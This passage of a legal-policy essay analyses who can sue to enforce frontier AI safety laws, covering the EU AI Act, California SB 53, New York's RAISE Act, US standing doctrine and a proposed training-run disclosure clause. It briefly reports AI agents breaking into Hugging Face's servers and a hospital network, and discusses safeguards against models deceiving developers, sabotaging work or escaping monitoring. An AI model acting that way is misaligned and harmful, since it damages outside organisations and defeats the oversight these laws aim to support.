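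The Commission told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Its position has some support in a recital, one of the Act's non-binding explanatory notes, which exempts purely internal use only if that use does not affect people's rights. An agent that breaks into another organisation's servers could easily affect those rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, thinks a case-by-case approach leaves too much uncertainty. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so it is difficult to apply to something that is not yet a product.

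The companies have a reasonable argument, since a law about products on the market is poorly suited to regulating work inside a laboratory. But if every unreleased model is exempt, the duty to manage risk from the start of training has little force until the company decides to sell. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that the reporting rule may not cover future incidents. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) raises the opposite concern for academic researchers, warning that publishing code and models alongside a paper could bring them under the Act.

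The Commission's decision determines who can bring this question to court. If it fines OpenAI, OpenAI can sue in Luxembourg, and the judges will have to interpret the exemption. If it decides the exemption applies and drops the matter, OpenAI will have no reason to sue, and the public will have no decision it can challenge. Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris and suffered the break-in, could still claim damages from OpenAI in a national court and ask that court to refer the question to Luxembourg.

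## How legislatures can grant or withhold the right to sue

The EU's AI Act lets people complain about AI models but gives most of them no way to make a court act on the complaint. The first American laws on frontier models mostly leave enforcement to attorneys general, although a legislature can give almost anyone a cause of action. A plaintiff in federal court also needs an injury, and no legislature can waive that requirement.

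### The first state laws

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | October 2026 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The same, and file a statement of ownership | Do not punish staff who report catastrophic risks |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a state office for missing statements | Attorney general |
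| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1,000 per violation |
| Private claim | Safety staff who suffer retaliation | None | None in the act itself |

The full duties in California and New York apply to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Under California's law, only the attorney general may sue for the penalty, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee. The lower maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company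 with the full duties.

New York's RAISE Act expressly denies a private right of action in its enforcement section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

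Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also comes close to controlling training. It bars a large developer from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Only a new office in the Department of Financial Services can penalize a developer for not filing, and the penalty is $1,000 a day. The state also charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme.

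California is the only one of the three whose frontier law gives private people a right to sue. Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation* (2026) notes that California's act, unlike Connecticut's, "offers a private right of action", but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents have that right. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can immediately ask for a court order that protects her job but does not stop the model she warned about, and she can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

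Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, including by removing contractors. An engineer on the training team whose job does not include safety may not qualify either, but she can still use California's general whistleblower law if she reports a breach.

Connecticut's attorney general can seek an injunction as well as the small penalty, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) preserves other remedies, so an employee can still use an older state law to seek reinstatement and back pay, normally within 90 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Faegre Drinker notes that the bill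 its legislature passed requires independent audits of whether developers keep their own safety commitments.

### Breaches that outsiders could not take to court

The first public dispute under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. This was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not used them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that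 the framework's wording was ambiguous.

A judge could have settled what the framework meant, but the Midas Project had no right to sue. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. If it did investigate and decided that OpenAI was right, the public may never find out.

California may offer a way around this. The state's unfair competition law lets a private plaintiff who has lost money sue over a business practice that breaks another law. In 2013 the California Supreme Court held that this can include a law that gives private people no right to sue. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek its penalty but preserves existing remedies. A customer who paid for GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore argue that she would not have bought it had she known about the missing safeguards. OpenAI would answer that the legislature wanted a single enforcer, and no court seems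 to have ruled on the point. The argument would be harder to make in New York, whose highest court held in 2013 that customers cannot use the general consumer law merely because a business has broken a statute that only officials can enforce.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack too minor for SB 53's reporting rule. The rule covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents attacked a company's servers without hurting anyone. It can also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

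Attorney General Rob Bonta could use other laws. His office opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When it announced the lawsuit that followed, the office argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments" (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Such spending would probably not give a private person standing in federal court. Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI without needing an AI statute.

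### What Congress might do

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web described it, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The burden would fall on the government, whereas under the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June, the company had to stop first and could argue later. Hunt also had great difficulty with the word "imminent". A government can usually establish standing easily, but under this draft it would have to prove something similar to win.

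The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the bill as too weak, Anthropic conceded that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The wording matters to private plaintiffs because a clause that overrode only state rules on safety frameworks would leave Hunt's negligence and nuisance claims alone, but one that overrode every state law "relating to" frontier models might end them.

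Two earlier bills, both introduced in September 2025, differ on whether private parties can sue. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI system, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue its developer under federal product liability law. It would override state law only where the two conflict. The bill would do little for someone who fears a training run, because her harm has not happened yet. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a government testing programme. It provides for fines of at least $1 million a day but not for private suits.

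Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses on that date, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Congress cannot create an injury

The wildlife groups in *Lujan* lost even though the statute let "any person" sue. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that Congress can "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise recognise, but that it must at least identify the injury and connect it to the people it allows to sue.

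The U.S. Supreme Court considered the limits of this power in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a search engine for information about people. Thomas Robins complained that his profile wrongly described him as a wealthy married man in his fifties with children, a job and a graduate degree. He was out of work and thought the errors would put employers off. He sued under the same credit-reporting statute as the TransUnion plaintiffs. Six justices held that breaking the statute was not automatically a concrete injury, since a wrong postcode, for example, would be unlikely to hurt anyone. They sent the case back, and the lower court found that errors about a person's job and family were serious enough for Robins to sue.

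Five years later, the majority in the TransUnion case said more firmly that Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence". If a law entitled every American to $1,000 whenever a developer skipped a safety test, almost none of them could therefore sue for the money in federal court. But Congress can give legal force to a harm that already exists, and it has the most freedom when the harm is a lack of information.

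### Ways to let more people in

A right to information would probably help the most people sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, was a "political committee" that had to publish its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission disagreed. Six justices held that the voters could sue because they lacked information that would have helped them judge candidates and that, on the voters' reading of the law, AIPAC had to publish. The voters could sue even though every other voter lacked the same information and the commission might later reach the same decision for another reason. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that a grievance shared by the whole public should be left to the political process.

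Later cases have narrowed *Akins* somewhat. The TransUnion majority said that missing information must have some adverse effect on the plaintiff, though it distinguished laws that require disclosure to the public at large. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit turned away a privacy group that wanted the government to publish a privacy assessment before collecting voter records. The judges thought Congress required these assessments to protect the people whose data the government collected, not to inform advocacy groups. So a legislature that wants to let the public enforce a duty to publish safety information should write that purpose into the statute.

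A legislature should also decide which information to make public. California requires developers to publish their frameworks but exempts their incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. An earlier version of the law would have made more of the internal assessments public, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court, as xAI did over California's rule on training data.

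A law on frontier models could also allow citizen suits like the NAACP's, with a notice period. But plaintiffs can more easily show injury from exhaust fumes than from a missing document, and the Justice Department's Article II objection could be raised against any claim for penalties.

A procedural right, such as a right to comment before an agency decides, relaxes part of the standing test, as it did in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The plaintiff still needs a concrete interest that the decision threatens, such as land below a dam, and wanting to comment is not enough.

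Legislatures can also authorize qui tam suits, in which a whistleblower sues in the government's name. Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower can keep up to 30% of the recovery. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that whistleblowers have standing in these suits because the government has in effect assigned them part of its claim. If a developer falsely told the Pentagon that it had tested whether a model could escape its test environment, an engineer who knew the truth could sue even though the false statement did her no harm. But the government has to be a customer, because it has no lost money to recover when a company trains a model for private clients. Congress could try offering informers a share of a fine in those cases.

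Such a scheme has to closely resemble the traditional qui tam suit. California lets employees sue for the state's penalties under its labour code and keep a share. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that this law was too different from a traditional qui tam statute to give federal standing to an employee who had not suffered the violation himself.

State legislatures have more freedom than Congress because state courts do not apply Article III. Illinois allows people to claim at least $1,000 from a company that takes their fingerprints or other biometric data without written consent. In 2019 its supreme court let a mother sue an amusement park that had scanned her 14-year-old son's thumb for a season pass, without showing that the scan had harmed him. When the same court held in 2023 that each scan was a separate violation, the hamburger chain White Castle estimated that it might owe its workers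 $17 billion. The legislature limited claims to one per person the next year. If a state let users claim damages for a developer's missing safety report, it would need such a limit from the start, because the developer could have hundreds of millions of users.

A legislature can also pay someone to sue. Pennsylvania has had an Office of Consumer Advocate since 1976 to represent utility customers before the regulator and in court. An AI advocate could do the same for the public if it had access to confidential test results and a budget that the regulator did not control. The law would have to give it the right to sue explicitly. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that a Labor Department official could not appeal a decision about an injured shipyard worker because the official was not a person "adversely affected or aggrieved", as the statute required. A federal advocate would also depend on the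 President's willingness to keep the post filled.

### Ways to keep people out

The simplest way to withhold the right to sue is to name one enforcer. People in Connecticut can normally sue over unfair trade practices, but the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2026) counted eight sections in three of the state's 2026 acts that treat a violation as an unfair trade practice and let only the attorney general enforce them. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, from Connecticut's main business association, CBIA, says the group worked with lawmakers to limit the provisions on frontier developers.

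Legislatures can also let people sue but set conditions that few can meet. Texas did this with its ownership thresholds for shareholders, and California did it more mildly with the lost-money rule in its unfair competition law.

Deadlines and the choice of court can matter just as much. When Congress passed the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban, it sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit and gave people 165 days to challenge the law itself. A single court avoids conflicting rulings, and in TikTok's case it decided quickly. But a family in Oregon would find it harder to bring a case in Washington than a company with lawyers there, and a short deadline could pass before outsiders learned that a training run had begun. Congress could go further for a data centre, as it did in 2023 for the Mountain Valley gas pipeline. It approved the pipeline's remaining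 permits itself and barred courts from reviewing them, leaving the D.C. Circuit to hear only challenges to that provision.

Preemption, the rule that a higher government's law displaces a lower one's, can remove private claims without mentioning standing. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient's heart catheter burst during surgery. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue the maker over its design under state law because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and a clause in federal law barred states from imposing different requirements. The next year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection sue over the drug's warning label. Congress had not written a comparable clause for drugs. A federal licensing law for AI models could therefore leave injured people with fewer claims than they have now if it included a clause like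 the one for medical devices.

SB 53 also preempts local rules adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, cannot give its residents a right to sue over such risks. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, so the department must base its challenges on a federal statute or the Constitution.

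A safe harbour gives a company a defence if it meets certain conditions. California officials may designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to the state's, so that a developer following the federal rule also complies with the state's. This avoids duplicate paperwork and seems reasonable, because breaking the federal rule then also breaks state law. Developers in California and New York also have a defence if they made a false statement about safety in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Both provisions affect whether the developer broke the law, so a plaintiff with standing could still lose.

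### A clause for a training run without a safety filing

Suppose Congress wanted residents to be able to challenge a developer that starts training without telling anyone about the risks. New York's section 1428 is the closest existing model, but it asks for little information and only officials can enforce it. A federal version might contain these rules:

1. A developer may not start a training run above a set size until it has published a safety statement. The statement must describe the model's expected dangerous abilities, how the company will contain it, and which kinds of outside systems an escaped model could most easily damage.
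2. The public then has 21 days to comment, and the developer must answer serious objections in writing before it starts.
3. Anyone who works with or depends on a system of the kind described may sue, as may an organisation on behalf of such members. Competing developers may not.
4. The plaintiff must give the developer and the regulator ten days' notice. She cannot sue if the regulator has already gone to court.
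5. If the statement is missing, the judge must suspend the run until the developer has published it and the comment period has ended. The judge does not decide whether the run is safe.

The best plaintiff would be someone like the head of computer security at a small hospital in Spokane, whose network an AI agent broke into last year. If a developer started a large training run without publishing anything, she would claim two injuries. First, she would lack information she would use to decide, for instance, whether to disconnect the hospital's scanners from the internet. Second, she would have lost the chance to object while the company could still change its plans, and the hospital's network would give her the concrete interest that a procedural right requires. She would have to show that the danger to the hospital is real enough, but not that the model will attack it. The earlier break-in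 would help show this danger, though it would not be conclusive.

Traceability would be easy to show, because her lack of information would result directly from the developer's failure to publish the statement, with no one else's decision in between. Hunt, by contrast, had to predict what millions of users and several competitors would do.

What the judge can order is a harder question. Publishing the statement would give her the information she lacks, so a judge might order only that and let the computers keep running. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the U.S. Navy had dropped bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico during training without the water-pollution permit it needed. The Supreme Court held that the judge could tell the Navy to apply for a permit and let the exercises continue, because Congress had not required an immediate halt. The word "must" in the fifth rule is meant to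 prevent a judge from letting the run continue in the same way. The lost chance to comment also strengthens the case for a halt, since comments are much less useful after the run has finished.

| Plaintiff | Order to publish | Order to suspend the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital security chief | Very likely | Probable, because she lost a chance to protect the hospital |
| Resident who wants to judge candidates' AI policies | Likely, under *Akins* | Doubtful |
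| Resident who fears the model but has no use for the statement | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Campaign group with no affected members | Uncertain | Unlikely |

The third rule would exclude everyone in the table except the security chief. Congress could widen the rule to let any voter demand publication, but it would be wise to put that broader right in a separate subsection so that a court could strike it down and keep the narrower one.

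Drafting can only partly solve the problem of timing. If the run lasts 90 days and the developer publishes the statement on day 60, just before the judge rules, the security chief has her information and may have no case left. A penalty for each day of delay would prevent her claim from becoming moot, but it would also let the Justice Department make the Article II argument it used against the NAACP. Congress would probably do better to require a fast hearing and let only the regulator collect penalties. An outsider also has to find out that the run has begun, which may take a whistleblower.

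The developer could also challenge the statute itself. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not a model's weights, and that rules requiring the government to approve models in advance could survive a legal challenge if Congress clearly authorised them and gave companies fair procedures. The clause is less restrictive than an approval rule, because a developer that publishes an alarming statement may still go ahead. The company would more likely object that the law forces it to speak and reveal its secrets. Allowing it to withhold technical details, as California does, would answer part of that objection but would also give the security chief less information.

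A state could adopt the same clause for its own courts and drop the third rule. California's legislature could probably let any resident sue, but the developer might respond by training its next model in Texas.

### The case for private enforcement

The main argument for letting private people enforce safety laws is that officials may fail to enforce them. An attorney general has thousands of other matters and may want to stay on good terms with a large employer. The federal government depends on frontier models, and in Mississippi it tried to end a lawsuit against one of its suppliers. Officials also change, and a company that expects a friendly attorney general for the next four years has less reason to follow its framework than one that could be sued by any of several people.

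The opposite complaint, that officials are too eager, is also common, and recent events give it some support. At least ten state attorneys general sued OpenAI between June and November 2026. But they sued after people had been hurt or an attack had become public, and most of their claims concern chatbots. Whether OpenAI followed its own framework in February attracted much less attention, although SB 53 was written for that kind of dispute.

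Rival developers are the most obvious candidates to misuse a private right to sue. A developer whose model is three months behind would gain a lot if a lawsuit delayed a competitor, and Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's mission showed how hard it is to separate a founder's grievance from a competitor's interest. The model clause excludes competing developers, but one could still fund a campaign group that has a member in a hospital. Congress could require plaintiffs to disclose who pays for the case.

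Even a suit brought in good faith causes delay. Adding a 21-day comment period to a 90-day training run lengthens the project by almost a quarter. Whether that is too long depends on how dangerous one thinks the model is, and people who expect great medical benefits from AI will count the delay itself as a harm. A developer can avoid most of the delay by publishing for comment while it is still preparing its data and computers.

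The objection that judges lack expertise is strong if they have to decide whether a framework is good enough, or whether a model's "long-range autonomy" was high enough to require safeguards. Even OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive test for the latter. The objection is much weaker if the judge only has to check whether a document exists and covers the required subjects. Environmental law suggests that plaintiffs will move from arguing that there is no study to arguing that the study is inadequate. Congress could reserve questions of adequacy for the regulator.

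Private suits could also make safety frameworks worse. California's SB 53 binds each large developer to a plan that it writes itself, and a more precise plan is easier to break. If anyone could sue over a breach, lawyers would advise companies to promise to "consider appropriate safeguards" rather than name specific ones. OpenAI has already benefited from ambiguous wording. This is a good reason not to allow private suits over all of SB 53 as it stands. A private right to sue would be safer to add if the law set the minimum content of a framework, because companies could then no longer protect themselves by promising less.
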